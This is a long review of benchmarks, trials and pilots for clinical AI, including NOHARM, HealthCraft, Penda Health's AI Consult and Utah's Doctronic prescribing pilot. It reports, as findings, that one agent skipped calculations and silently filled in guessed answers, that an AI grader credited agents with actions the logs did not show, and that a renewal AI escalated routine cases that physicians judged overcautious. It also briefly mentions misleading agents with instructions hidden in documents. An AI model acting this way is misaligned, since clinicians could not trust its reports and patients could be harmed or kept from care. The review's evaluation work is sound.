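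Sometimes an entry is correct but too vague. The diagnosis code for the woman with adrenal insufficiency did not specify the cause. Claude Opus 4.6 searched for related diagnoses and for a pituitary hormone result that would have helped to identify the cause, but found neither. It could have stated that the cause was uncertain, or given more weight to the steroid eye drops on her medication list. Someone could also deliberately mislead an agent through the record, for example by hiding instructions in a message or an uploaded document.

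*HealthAgentBench* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) directly tested whether agents can find faulty data. The researchers planted impossible values, inconsistent entries and conflicting personal details in hospital tables with more than 800,000 rows in total, and asked agents to find them without saying where to look. To pass an audit, an agent had to find every important group of errors. Claude Opus 5.5, the best agent, passed four of the eight audits.

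The same agent passed all six tasks that asked specific questions about records, and answered all 51 questions correctly whether it received them in separate groups or all together. The older Claude Opus 5 got 48 right in separate groups but only 27 together. In the combined task, it skipped 24 calculations and filled in the most common answers from the training examples instead. A clinician could not tell such guesses from calculated results without seeing the calculation behind each answer.

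## Counting harm: the NOHARM study and tests of AI graders

An agent fails a PhysicianBench task whether it forgets a follow-up date or recommends a dangerous drug. Accuracy scores also weight all errors equally, so two equally accurate agents can differ greatly in how much harm they do.

In an invented example, two agents each write plans for 100 patients. A mild harm counts as 1 point, a moderate one as 8 and a severe one as 24.

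| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct plans | 90 | 90 |
| Needless test (mild) | 8 | 5 |
| Wrong drug (moderate) | 2 | 1 |
| Emergency referral left out (severe) | 0 | 4 |
| Total harm | 24 | 109 |
| Expected harm per patient | 0.24 | 1.09 |

Both agents are 90% accurate, but B does about four and a half times as much harm. B would still be more harmful if severe errors counted the same as moderate ones.

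Errors of commission are harmful things the agent recommends or does, such as ordering needless tests or the wrong drugs. In an error of omission, the patient is harmed because the agent left out a needed question, test, referral or treatment. Omissions account for 96 of B's 109 points. A score that counted only commissions would give A 24 points and B 13, and a hospital relying on it would choose the wrong agent.

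Neither the missed-referral rate in general practice nor the dangerous-miss rate for chest pain measures the harm in a whole treatment plan.

### From specialists' ratings to a harm score

*First, do NOHARM* (2025) introduced a benchmark, NOHARM, that does attempt this. A Stanford-led team took 100 cases, ten from each of ten specialties, from electronic consultations like those used to build PhysicianBench. It added ten slightly altered versions of each case, for 1,100 tasks in total. Versions of the same case tend to produce similar results, so based on the team's correlation figures, the 1,100 tasks provide only about as much statistical information as 115 to 185 independent ones.

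The team listed what a doctor might do in each case by asking eight language models for good and bad suggestions. It merged 17,278 suggestions into 4,249 distinct actions, about 42 per case. Three physicians, at least two of them specialists, then rated each action from 1 to 9 without seeing one another's ratings. An action rated 7 to 9 is appropriate, and leaving it out is an error of omission. An action rated 1 to 3 is inappropriate, and recommending it is an error of commission. Ratings of 4 to 6 mean the balance of benefit and harm is uncertain.

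The physicians also judged how severe each harm would be, using World Health Organization definitions. An error counted as severe only if all three agreed, and otherwise the team downgraded it to moderate. The severe-harm rate is the share of cases with at least one severe error.

The main score is a version of F1 that weights mild, moderate and severe harms 1:8:24. Suppose a case has seven appropriate actions. Omitting one would cause severe harm, omitting either of two others would cause moderate harm, and omitting any of the remaining four would cause mild harm. Their weights add up to 24 + 16 + 4 = 44. A model that misses only the most important action recommends six of the seven, but its weighted recall is 20/44, or 45%.

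The team chose these weights because nearby values ranked the models in almost the same order. Nobody measured whether a severe harm is 24 times as bad as a mild one, so the ranking of the models is more trustworthy than the size of the gaps between their scores.

### How often the advice could do severe harm

The July 2026 version of *First, do NOHARM* covers 20 language models and four clinical AI tools that look up medical references before answering. Their severe-harm rates ranged from 2.9% to 24.6%, compared with 37% for doing nothing. These rates measure potential harm in selected cases, and no patient received the advice.

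In one case, a 68-year-old woman with advanced melanoma had a serious reaction to an infusion of the cancer drug nivolumab and wanted to continue treatment. GPT-5.5 advised withholding the next dose and referring her urgently to an allergist. Gemini 2.5 Pro advised going ahead with a slower infusion and preventive drugs, which risked a worse reaction.

That was an error of commission, but more than 80% of severe errors were omissions. A plan to do nothing can hardly fail except by omission, so its result implies that about 37% of the cases contain an action that all three physicians considered critical. If four-fifths of the worst system's severe errors were omissions, it left out a critical action in roughly half of those cases.

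The 80% figure probably overstates omissions' share of harm in medicine generally. Primary care doctors had asked a specialist about every patient in the study, so most of the patients probably needed something done. Among healthy people with minor complaints, needless tests and drugs would make up more of the harm. The scoring also favors finding omissions, because an action that a model implies but doesn't state can count as left out, while a dangerous suggestion that isn't among the listed actions may not count at all.

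Good scores on other benchmarks don't guarantee a low rate of severe harm. In an earlier version of the paper, those scores typically accounted for about half of the variation in severe-error rates across all models, but only 9% among the better half. Part of this drop is a statistical effect, because correlations usually weaken when the models being compared are more alike. Still, a hospital choosing among the leading models would learn little about their safety from their benchmark scores.

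The clinical AI tools did better than the general models. Part of their lead may come from the instructions, since the general models did their best only when prompted for a complete plan, and the clinical tools did not need that prompt. Because the team had published 30% of the cases, it also checked for memorized answers. It deliberately built two systems that used the published answers, and both did much better on the public cases than on the private ones. None of the evaluated systems showed that pattern.

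### Physicians and second opinions

The same paper reports a randomized study of 101 US generalist physicians. Each wrote plans for six cases: two without AI, two with access to GPT-5.4 and two with any resource they liked. Plans scored significantly higher in both conditions that allowed AI than in the one without it.

However, physicians with AI still scored lower than many AI systems alone. Those who consulted GPT-5.4 sent it an average of 1.8 messages per case and often left its valuable recommendations out of their plans. The team calculated that adding all of GPT-5.4's recommendations to the physicians' own plans would have scored higher than both the physicians and GPT-5.4 as they had used it, so the physicians evidently knew things that the model's recommendations lacked.

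The comparison may be somewhat unfair to the physicians. Language models supplied the list of possible actions, so a sound idea that only doctors would think of may receive no credit. A doctor writing to a colleague may also omit routine steps that both take for granted. The models received nearly the same instructions as the physicians, which makes the comparison fairer, but the models are more likely to write everything down.

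A second model can catch some of the first one's errors. The team tried letting a model review its own plan, letting another model revise it, and letting one model combine several independent plans. Reviewing another model's plan improved the score by 2.6 percentage points more than self-review. The choice of final reviewer mattered more, and only strong reviewers improved the score significantly. A weaker final reviewer could make the plan worse, presumably because it removed good recommendations or added bad ones.

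NOHARM scores a single written recommendation, so it can't measure harm that builds up over many steps, as errors do in PhysicianBench's long tasks.

### Do AI graders notice unsafe actions?

The AI grader in NOHARM has the fairly easy task of matching a model's recommendations to actions that physicians have already rated, and its matches agreed well with physicians' own (kappa above 0.8). A grader that has to decide itself whether an action is safe also needs medical judgment. *No-Harm-Jury A Jury-Based Multi-Dimensional Harm Evaluation Framework for Medical AI Responses* (2026) cites a study by Nasser in which different language models showed essentially no agreement with each other on absolute scores, although each was consistent with itself.

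*Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (Ghafouri, November 2026) tested graders by putting known errors into correct sequences of actions on MedAgentBench tasks. Ghafouri started with 193 correct sequences, 137 from real agent runs and 56 from scripts, and made 416 faulty copies, each with one of eight kinds of error. Another 60 copies contained only harmless changes, such as a different order of fields.

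Six open-weight models then judged each sequence separately. The results below are for graders that saw the agent's reasoning, its requests and what the record returned, and were told to check every step.

| Grader | Faulty sequences flagged | Sound sequences flagged |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss 120B | 96% | 14% |
| Qwen3 32B | 89% | 5% |
| Qwen3 8B | 87% | 13% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85% | 3% |
| MedGemma 27B (medical) | 78% | 3% |
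| gpt-oss 20B | 71% | 1% |

The grader that catches the most errors is not necessarily the most useful. If 10 of every 1,000 sequences were faulty, gpt-oss 120B would, at these rates, catch nearly all of them but also flag about 139 sound ones, so more than nine in ten of its warnings would be false. The smaller gpt-oss 20B would catch seven and raise about ten false alarms. A hospital with few staff to check warnings might prefer the smaller model if something else caught the remaining three errors.

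The graders' accuracy depended heavily on what they could see. With only the task and the final answer, they flagged 54% of sound sequences and could not tell them apart from faulty ones. False alarms fell to 39% when the graders also saw the agent's requests, and to 7% when they saw the data the record returned as well. Adding the agent's reasoning did not help overall, and it made misreported clinical values harder to detect, perhaps because a confident explanation leads the grader to overlook the evidence.

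Graders were best at detecting wrong details in an order, such as the patient or the dose, worse at detecting missing steps, and worst at detecting when the agent had misreported a clinical value. Sometimes a grader identified the problem but still passed the sequence. Ghafouri read 40 explanations for "safe" verdicts and found nine that mentioned a contradiction with the record. Clearer instructions about what counts as unsafe might fix some of these mistakes.

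Medical training did not make the graders better at this. MedGemma did worse than Gemma 3, the general model of the same size. It was the only grader to miss any of the nine most dangerous overdoses, and it missed four.

MedAgentBench's grader accepted all 38 sequences in which the agent skipped a required laboratory check, so high scores on that benchmark could include unsafe work. However, a stricter rule-based program found a missing check in only nine (1.5%) of 587 unaltered runs that had passed, so the scores of the two agents in this study were not greatly inflated.

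Together, that program and a majority vote of the six graders caught 97% of the planted errors, compared with 87% for the vote alone. But all the sound sequences had passed the program before Ghafouri selected them, so the study can't show how many false alarms the program would add. The study also used short tasks with one error each. None of the graders is a current leading model, and a newer one might do considerably better.

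### HealthCraft: one violation cancels the reward

An agent in training learns to do whatever its graders reward. *HealthCraft* (Dent, 2026) describes an emergency-medicine environment, intended for both evaluation and training, in which a safety violation reduces the reward for the whole episode to zero. The agent works in a simulated FHIR record with 24 tools for actions such as searching, ordering, and discharging or transferring patients. The 195 tasks have 2,255 yes-or-no criteria, of which 515 are safety-critical.

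An agent commits a violation if it fails any safety-critical criterion, for example by ordering a blood thinner for a patient who may have a torn aorta. Any violation reduces the reward to zero. Otherwise, the reward is the share of criteria that the agent met, so an agent that misses one routine criterion out of eleven receives 0.91.

This rule prevents an agent from offsetting a lethal mistake with good documentation, but it treats all violations alike, even though Dent's safety-critical points include both checking an insurer's approval and avoiding deadly drugs. The rule also gives the agent no incentive to limit the damage after a first violation, since it can't lose any more reward. Weighting violations by severity would keep that incentive.

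| | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Met every criterion | 24.8% of runs | 12.6% |
| At least one safety violation | 27.5% of runs | 34.0% |
| Passed all three runs of a task | 13.8% of tasks | 3.1% |
| Met every criterion in multi-step workflows | 1.0% of runs | 0% |

About half of each model's runs had no safety violation but failed some other criterion, so the pass rate alone would be a poor measure of how dangerous the agents were.

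Every tool responds instantly and, as in the chest pain study, the patient does not get worse while the agent works. Dent calls this the environment's largest departure from reality. An agent trained there could learn to be so thorough that the delay would kill a real patient.

The results also depend on the software and the grader. Fixing six faults in the environment raised GPT-5.4's average reward from 0.26 to 0.55 and lowered Claude's from 0.73 to 0.63, which closed most of the gap between them. An AI grader decides nearly two-thirds of the criteria. For 44 of these, Dent had a program check the log of the agent's actions, then compared 264 of the AI grader's verdicts with the program's. In 46 of the 264 comparisons, the AI grader had credited the agent with something the log did not show. Five of the six disagreements about safety-critical criteria were of this kind, so the published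 violation rates are probably too low.

Most of the tasks require the agent to act, which makes errors of commission harder to detect. Dent added ten tasks in which the right decision is to hold back, and ran Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 three times on each. In four of six runs, the agents gave an insulin infusion to a patient whose condition came from alcohol rather than diabetes. In two of six, they gave a clot-dissolving drug to a patient who could not speak because of low blood sugar. A harm score that counts omissions must also include cases like these, or an agent could improve its score by ordering everything.

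### Checking the grader on severe errors

A useful harm score weights errors by severity, counts omissions, and relies on a grader that clinicians have checked on unsafe cases as well as typical ones. Developers can easily neglect the check on unsafe cases, because a grader that misses all of them can still score well. If clinicians judge 5% of an agent's plans unsafe, a grader that labels every plan safe will agree with them 95% of the time.

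Clinicians therefore need to collect or construct enough severe errors to measure how many the grader misses. Five of Ghafouri's six graders caught all 12 errors in the highest category of harm, but a grader that misses 22% of such errors would have a one in twenty chance of catching 12 in a row. To show with 95% confidence that a grader misses no more than 5%, clinicians would need to see it catch 59 out of 59. They should also confirm which errors belong in that category, because Ghafouri assigned severity using written rules that no clinician had reviewed.

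## A decision aid in Kenyan clinics: Penda Health's AI Consult

AI Consult checks a clinician's work much as an AI grader checks an agent's, but it does so while the patient is still in the clinic. Penda Health, which runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, built it into its electronic record. It advises clinicians, who make every decision, and it cannot order a test, prescribe a drug or refer a patient. But clinicians have used it in thousands of real visits, so researchers could observe what busy staff do with an AI system's advice and how their patients fare afterwards.

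Most of Penda's patients see a clinical officer, who has completed three years of training and a one-year supervised internship. The first version of AI Consult, from February 2024, gave advice only when the clinician clicked a button. Clinicians used it in about 60% of visits, according to *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025). In January 2025, Penda introduced a second version that runs in the background of every visit.

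### A check at each step

Whenever the clinician finishes typing in one of five fields and moves on, the record system sends OpenAI's GPT-4o everything the clinician has entered so far, without the patient's name. The fields are the main complaint, the clinical notes (history and examination), tests, diagnosis and medication. The model's instructions include Kenyan guidelines, Penda's own protocols and examples of problems at each level of severity. The model returns a color, a reason and a suggested action.

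| Signal | Meaning | What appears | What the clinician must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | No concerns | A checkmark | Nothing |
| Yellow | Moderate concern | A ringing bell | Nothing, but can open the advice |
| Red | Safety-critical problem | A pop-up window | View and acknowledge it before continuing |

After acknowledging a red alert, the clinician can still leave the decision unchanged. If the clinician changes it, the model checks the new version.

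In one visit, a 17-month-old child had diarrhea, and the clinician prescribed the antibiotic metronidazole although a stool test had found no parasites. After a red alert flagged this, the clinician removed the drug. In another visit, a two-year-old's blood test showed anemia, but the clinician had diagnosed only bacterial tonsillitis. After a red alert about the omission, the clinician added a diagnosis of iron deficiency anemia. The published alert did not flag the tonsillitis diagnosis, even though the child's strep test was negative.

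Penda first considered running the checks only when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then clinicians had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to take back. Early versions also raised too many red alerts about gaps in the patient's history, so Penda relaxed that rule but kept the red alert for missing vital signs.

### The 2025 study

Korom and colleagues compared visits at 15 clinics from January 30 to April 18, 2025. Penda randomly gave half the clinicians at each clinic access to AI Consult. For the other half, the software ran silently and logged the alerts it would have shown. The analysis covers 57 clinicians with the tool and 49 without.

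The paper reports a total of 39,849 visits, but its two groups add up to 39,579. Two digits were probably swapped in the number of visits with the tool, which is 20,589 in the paper but 20,859 in OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025).

A panel of 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits. They did not know that the study concerned an AI tool or which clinicians had it. They scored the history, tests, diagnosis and treatment from 1 to 5, and a score of 1 or 2 counted as an error.

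The main results cover March 1 onward, after a one-month introductory period. The paper reports that the tool averted one diagnostic error per 18.1 visits, or about 55 per 1,000 visits (1,000 / 18.1). Since this is a 16% reduction, it implies about 345 diagnostic errors per 1,000 visits without the tool. The other rows are calculated the same way.

| Type of error | Relative reduction, first month | Relative reduction, main period | Errors per 1,000 visits without the tool | Errors per 1,000 visits with the tool |
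|---|---|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 16.7% | 31.8% | 278 | 190 |
| Investigations | 13.8% | 10.3% | 349 | 313 |
| Diagnosis | 6.4% | 16.0% | 345 | 290 |
| Treatment | 4.3% | 12.7% | 566 | 494 |

All four reductions in the main period were statistically significant, but the reduction for investigations was no longer significant after adjustment for differences between clinicians, clinics and patients.

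More than half of visits had treatment errors, but the definition of an error is broad. It includes minor dosing mistakes and antibiotics that cover more bacteria than necessary, and most patients would recover regardless. Even when the last treatment check was green, the physicians found a treatment error in 33.6% of visits, compared with 68.1% when it was red.

Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients whose clinicians had the tool reported not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. The difference could easily be due to chance, and only about 39% of patients answered the follow-up call. Whether patients sought care elsewhere turned out to be a misleading measure. Patients who received inappropriate drugs were less likely to go elsewhere than those who received only appropriate ones (7.9% against 12.3%), presumably because they had wanted those drugs.

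Staff filed 12 safety reports, seven about patients in the AI group and five about the others. Penda's reviewers found no case in which the tool's advice had caused harm. In three AI-group cases the tool failed to prevent harm, including one in which a woman in early pregnancy received a drug that is unsafe at that stage. Staff can only report problems they notice, so these reports are weak evidence that the advice was always safe.

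### Alerts that clinicians can ignore

Two of the safety reports concerned deaths. One patient was a young adult with chest pain whose clinician did not have access to AI Consult. The software had logged several red alerts recommending a closer examination of the heart and lungs, without showing them to the clinician. The other patient was an infant with vomiting, fever and low blood oxygen, whose clinician did have access. The tool raised red alerts recommending oxygen and another check of the child's breathing, but it is unclear whether the clinician saw them. This happened in the first month, when red alerts did not appear reliably.

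In that month, 35–40% of visits in both groups ended with a red alert unresolved, counting the silent alerts for clinicians without access to the tool. Penda then began to teach and encourage clinicians to use the tool. Colleagues coached them at each clinic, and managers told them how often they left red alerts unresolved and how they ranked against their peers. The share of visits with unresolved red alerts fell to 20% in the AI group and stayed at about 40% in the group without access.

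Clinicians with the tool also began to make fewer mistakes in the first place. The share of their visits in which the first check came back red fell from 45% to 35%, while it stayed at 45–50% for clinicians without the tool. But among the clinicians who ignored the most alerts, the share had risen again by the end of the study.

Korom and colleagues conclude that this active support was crucial. The drop in unresolved alerts is good evidence for that, but the error rates are less clear evidence. The reductions in diagnostic and treatment errors were larger after coaching began, but their margins of error overlap so much that the difference could be due to chance. Penda had also made the software faster and more reliable during the first month. Because only the AI group received the coaching, the main results measure the combined effect of the tool and the coaching. Regular feedback on performance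 might have reduced errors somewhat even without a language model.

The ranking also gave clinicians a reason to clear red alerts. Because AI Consult reads only the record, they can sometimes do this by adding a sentence to the note instead of changing the patient's care.

Requiring clinicians to follow the tool's advice would stop them from ignoring useful alerts, but it would also make them follow advice that is wrong. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, Agweyu, Mwanik and colleagues (2026) had physicians review 1,469 visits in which clinicians used the 2024 version. The tool gave actively harmful advice in 115 visits (7.8%), and in 67 of those the advice appeared in the final notes. Clinicians left 62% of all notes unchanged, so they were not accepting everything, but they were poor at filtering out the harmful suggestions.

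Penda's own audit of the same version had found no harmful advice in 99 cases. If the true rate were 7.8%, the chance of finding none would be less than one in 1,000. The cases came from different periods, and the outside reviewers may have used a stricter definition of harm. Even so, a clinic should not rely only on its own staff to judge whether its tool is safe.

### Better notes or better care?

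The physicians who rated the 2025 visits relied on the clinicians' notes and never saw the patients. The notes that AI Consult had influenced were longer, at about 600 characters compared with 490 by the end of the study. A fuller note can earn a better rating even if the care is the same. For example, the rating guide gave the lowest treatment score to an antibiotic that the documented findings did not justify. If the tool prompts a clinician to record a finding that does justify the antibiotic, raters no longer count the prescription as an error, even though the patient takes the same drug.

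The results fit this concern. The largest reduction was in history-taking errors, which depend most on how much the clinician writes down. Korom and colleagues also had two OpenAI models rate the notes. Treatment errors fell by 21.5% and 19.1% in the models' ratings, compared with 12.7% in the physicians' ratings. They acknowledge that this may be because clinicians had learned to write notes that satisfy a language model.

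Clinicians sometimes changed the treatment itself, as with the child's metronidazole, so better notes cannot be the whole explanation. An alert can also lead to a new finding. In NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians*, clinical officer Vyonne Njeri describes a four-month-old boy who seemed to have a cold. A yellow alert about his fast heart rate prompted her to listen to his heart, and she heard a murmur. A specialist confirmed a heart defect.

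The physicians often disagreed about whether a visit contained an error (kappa 0.22 to 0.29). They did not know which group a visit came from, so random disagreement would be more likely to hide a difference between the groups than to create one.

*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) directly tested whether ratings of notes can be trusted, at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria. A community health worker assessed each patient, wrote a care plan and revised it after feedback from a language model. A physician then examined and treated the same patient, and later compared the original and revised plans without knowing which was which.

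The health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients. Academic physicians who read the notes preferred the revised plans, but the physicians who had examined the patients saw little or no improvement. After the feedback, health workers ordered fewer malaria tests that would have come back negative, but more anemia and urinary infection tests that would have. They followed about a third of the model's recommendations and were only slightly better than chance at picking the ones that brought their plans closer to the physician's.

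These health workers had less clinical training than Penda's clinical officers and used a different tool, so the result does not prove that AI Consult improves only the notes and not the care. It does show that reviewers can prefer AI-assisted notes even when a doctor who knows the patient sees hardly any difference. The 2025 error reductions therefore probably overstate how much care improved.

### OpenAI's role and longer visits

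OpenAI makes the model that AI Consult runs on. It also funded the 2025 study, employed seven of the 18 authors, helped analyze and report the results, and selected the physicians who rated the notes. The blinding makes it unlikely that the raters favored the tool, and the researchers published their analysis code. But privacy rules prevent them from releasing the patient data, so outsiders cannot fully check the analysis.

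The tool also seemed to lengthen visits. The median visit took 16.4 minutes with AI Consult and 13.0 without. At that rate, clinicians would spend roughly 48 extra minutes for each treatment error they avoided, although that time also helped them avoid other errors. Njeri's team may see five or six patients an hour, and an extra 3.4 minutes per visit would cut that to about four. Korom and colleagues reply that clinicians spent the extra time responding to alerts, and that those with the tool made fewer treatment errors even in visits of the same length. That second comparison relies on ratings by GPT-4.1, one of the models whose ratings showed larger benefits than the physicians' ratings did.

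### A randomized trial with patient outcomes

A later trial at Penda was more independent and measured patient outcomes. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult from April to July 2025, and published the results in *Nature Medicine* in 2026 as *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. The Gates Foundation paid for the trial. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice for developing the tool but had no part in designing or analyzing the trial. Two authors hold stock options in Penda.

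The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned care at a higher level, and safety events such as a missed diagnosis or death. Researchers telephoned patients on days 3 and 14 and reached nearly all of them. Six Kenyan family physicians then judged the reported events without knowing which clinicians had the tool.

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with AI Consult and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the plausible range was from 45% lower to 8% higher. NPR reported this as a 23% decrease in treatment failures, although the AI group had slightly more failures before adjustment.

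The adjustment reverses the direction of the result because the two groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. At the Zimmerman clinic, for example, clinicians with the tool saw 1,088 of the 1,489 patients, while at Pipeline they saw 90 of 675. If the tool was more common at clinics where treatment fails more often, the raw percentages make it look worse than it was. Adjusting for this is reasonable, but the benefit appears only after adjustment and could still be due to chance, so it is weak evidence that the tool helps.

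The panel reviewed 2,000 notes and again rated those written with AI Consult higher, including on their diagnoses and treatment plans. Visits took a median of 11 minutes in both groups, so the tool need not slow clinicians down much. It cost about four cents per patient, less than the 15 cents per patient the AI group saved on antibiotics.

However, specific decisions hardly changed. Among patients with a temperature of at least 38°C, 76% received antibiotics with the tool and 79% without it. The trial also found no improvement in the diagnosis of high blood pressure or of malnutrition in children. Some of these groups were small, so the trial could have missed modest improvements, but the contrast between better-rated notes and nearly unchanged decisions is similar to the one in Kano.

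The panel also reviewed 1,000 red alerts. It judged 918 mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 42 at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel considered their response unjustified in 716 cases. Even if those included all 195 cases in which clinicians followed the advice fully, the panel found the response unjustified in at least 521 of the 805 cases in which they did not fully follow it, so most of these departures were not corrections of the tool's mistakes.

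This may partly explain the lack of a clear benefit. The trial added no incentives to use the tool because Agweyu and colleagues wanted to measure its effect in routine care. It also started only four days after the earlier study ended and assigned the clinicians to groups again. Some clinicians without the tool had therefore probably used it for weeks and may have kept what they learned, which would make the groups more alike.

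### From fewer errors to better outcomes

A rough calculation from the two studies shows why even a real reduction in errors might be hard to detect in patients' outcomes. Without the tool, about 566 of every 1,000 visits in the 2025 study contained a treatment error, while only about 20 of every 1,000 patients in the trial had a treatment failure. Even if errors caused all of those failures, only about one error in 28 would lead to a failure. Preventing 72 errors per 1,000 patients would then prevent between two and three failures.

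The trial was far too small to detect that. It was designed to detect a halving of treatment failures, from 20 to 10 per 1,000. Under the same assumptions, detecting a drop from 20 to 17.5 would take nearly 140,000 patients. Bilal Mateen, the trial's senior author, told NPR that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000.

The calculation assumes that the errors the tool prevents are as dangerous as the average error. The benefit could be greater if the tool mainly prevents dangerous errors, such as a missed heart defect, but there may be no benefit if it mainly prompts clinicians to write fuller notes.

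Alastair Denniston, another of the trial's researchers, similarly says in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* that many primary care patients have conditions that clear up on their own, so better reasoning by clinicians may change little that researchers can measure. This explanation is fair, but it would apply equally to a tool that did not help patients, so it isn't evidence that AI Consult helps them.

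The trial's results make a very large benefit unlikely, but a modest one is still possible. They are also reassuring about common harms, since hospitalization or death occurred in 14 patients with the tool and 17 without, and the reviewers did not attribute any of these events to it. With so few events, however, the trial could not rule out rare harms. GPT-4o was already old when the results appeared. A newer model would probably give better advice, but clinicians would still have to act on it.

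A trial with fewer than 140,000 patients could detect a difference if it enrolled patients at higher risk, such as infants with fever, because serious outcomes are more common among them. Researchers could also have a second clinician examine a sample of patients, as in Kano, to find out whether diagnosis and treatment improved along with the notes.

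## Permission to act: Utah's prescribing pilots and agents in hospital records

AI Consult can only advise a clinician, but Utah has allowed two companies to use AI to prescribe. Doctronic's AI renews prescriptions that a clinician has already written, and Nolla Health's AI issues new ones for acne. In the first stage of both pilots, physicians approve every prescription before it is issued. In the second they review every prescription afterwards, and in the third they check only a sample.

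Utah normally allows only licensed professionals to prescribe. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which the legislature created in 2024, can suspend particular rules for one company for a limited time. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, the office must work with the agency that regulates the industry to do this. For these pilots, that agency is the Division of Professional Licensing, which promises not to take action against the company for practicing without a license as long as the company follows its approved plan.

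### How Doctronic renews a prescription

Utah's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) describes how Doctronic's system renews a prescription. The patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The system checks the prescription against Surescripts, a national database of pharmacy records. The patient then answers questions about the drug's purpose, effectiveness and side effects, and about other medication, allergies, recent illness and any blood tests that are due. If the answers fit its guidelines, the system renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days and sends it to a pharmacy, marked as coming from an AI.

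Doctronic's AI may not start a drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. It must pass the patient to a physician if:

- Surescripts shows a newer prescription with a different dose or schedule
- the patient's information is contradictory
- the case is complex or falls outside the guidelines
- the patient's condition suggests a complication of the drug
- the patient or the pharmacist asks for a physician

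Once it has gathered the facts, the AI can therefore only renew or escalate. This is much simpler than managing a patient in general practice, but the AI can still make the same two errors. It can miss a referral by renewing a drug for someone a doctor should have seen, or make an unnecessary one by escalating a routine request.

The list of about 190 drugs ranges from vitamin D to blood thinners. It includes hydrocortisone for adrenal insufficiency, which the tired woman in PhysicianBench may have been taking at too low a dose. Doctronic's AI could not have raised her dose, so to help her it would have had to recognize that her fatigue and fast heartbeat were reasons to escalate, even though her prescription was valid and her request looked routine.

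### Renewing without the full record

Doctronic's AI can renew a prescription without seeing the patient's health record, which contains their kidney function, blood pressure and recent diagnoses. Surescripts shows which drugs a pharmacy has dispensed, but not this information. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) recommends encouraging access to the record rather than requiring it. Doctronic would ask patients to share their records or accept a free telehealth visit, and would note the reason if they declined both.

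The Office argues that a strict requirement would hold the AI to a higher standard than existing services. Telehealth companies already renew drugs for patients whose records they cannot see, and Utah pharmacists can dispense an emergency refill without contacting the prescriber. A strict requirement would also exclude people with no regular doctor, about 22% of Utah adults by one estimate. But the Office concedes that past results matter most for long-term illness, which the pilot targets.

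Two of its reasons for leniency are weaker than they look. One is that physicians still review every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy, but in the second phase they will review renewals only afterwards, when the patient may already be taking the drug. The other is that the list excludes drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. Yet the list includes metformin, several statins and the thyroid hormone levothyroxine, and the memorandum itself names kidney tests for metformin, liver tests for statins and thyroid tests as useful parts of a full record.

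The Office also proposed tighter rules for some of the riskier drugs:

| Drug | Proposed change |
|---|---|
| Flecainide and similar drugs for irregular heartbeat | Remove from the list |
| Apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel, which prevent clots | Ask about bleeding, new drugs and planned procedures before each refill; physician visit at about day 90; current laboratory results on file |
| Prednisone and similar steroids | No renewal of short courses; for long-term prednisone, physician visit at day 60 and every three months afterwards |
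| Chlorthalidone, a diuretic | Blood test within 30 days of the first refill; physician visit at day 90 |

These are sensible changes, but the Office proposed them four months after the launch, in response to public comments from members of the state's pharmacy and medical boards. Utah clinicians had removed several drugs from the list in an earlier review, but the board members still found problems, which suggests that a few expert reviewers are not enough to catch every dangerous drug.

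### What the first renewals showed

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives results for the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the physician didn't agree, they asked for more information and a second physician reviewed the case. At least one of the two physicians found the renewal appropriate for 97% of the AI's recommendations. For every 1,000 requests, the AI would recommend about 720 renewals. The first physician would question about 65 of them, and neither physician would find about 22 of them appropriate.

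The 97% figure is too favorable because a second physician reviewed only the renewals that the first had questioned, so the second review could only remove objections. A second physician would probably have objected to some of the renewals that the first accepted. The reviewers also worked for Doctronic, although the state has started an independent review.

The AI escalated the remaining 28% of cases, and physicians thought 31% of those escalations were overcautious. Adam Oskowitz, a co-founder of Doctronic, says the company can "tune the system" to approve more. This would reduce unnecessary escalations, but the agreement rate from the first results may not apply to the newly approved cases, which the old version would have escalated.

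Doctronic has also advertised a much higher figure, saying that its system matches clinicians' decisions 99.2% of the time (Fortune, 2026). According to the proposal attached to the agreement, this is how often the AI's treatment plan agreed with the clinician's in a study of 500 urgent-care telehealth visits. The AI's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in only 81% of those visits. The study did not test renewals, and the company's founders were among its authors.

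After about three months, neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. When its AI and the physicians disagreed, Doctronic rated the risk as minor to moderate at most. Outside testers who tried to misuse the system found possible weaknesses, though the Office judged that typical users were unlikely to be harmed. The Office did not yet have robust evidence of benefit, because most measurements of benefit come in later phases.

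### New prescriptions for acne

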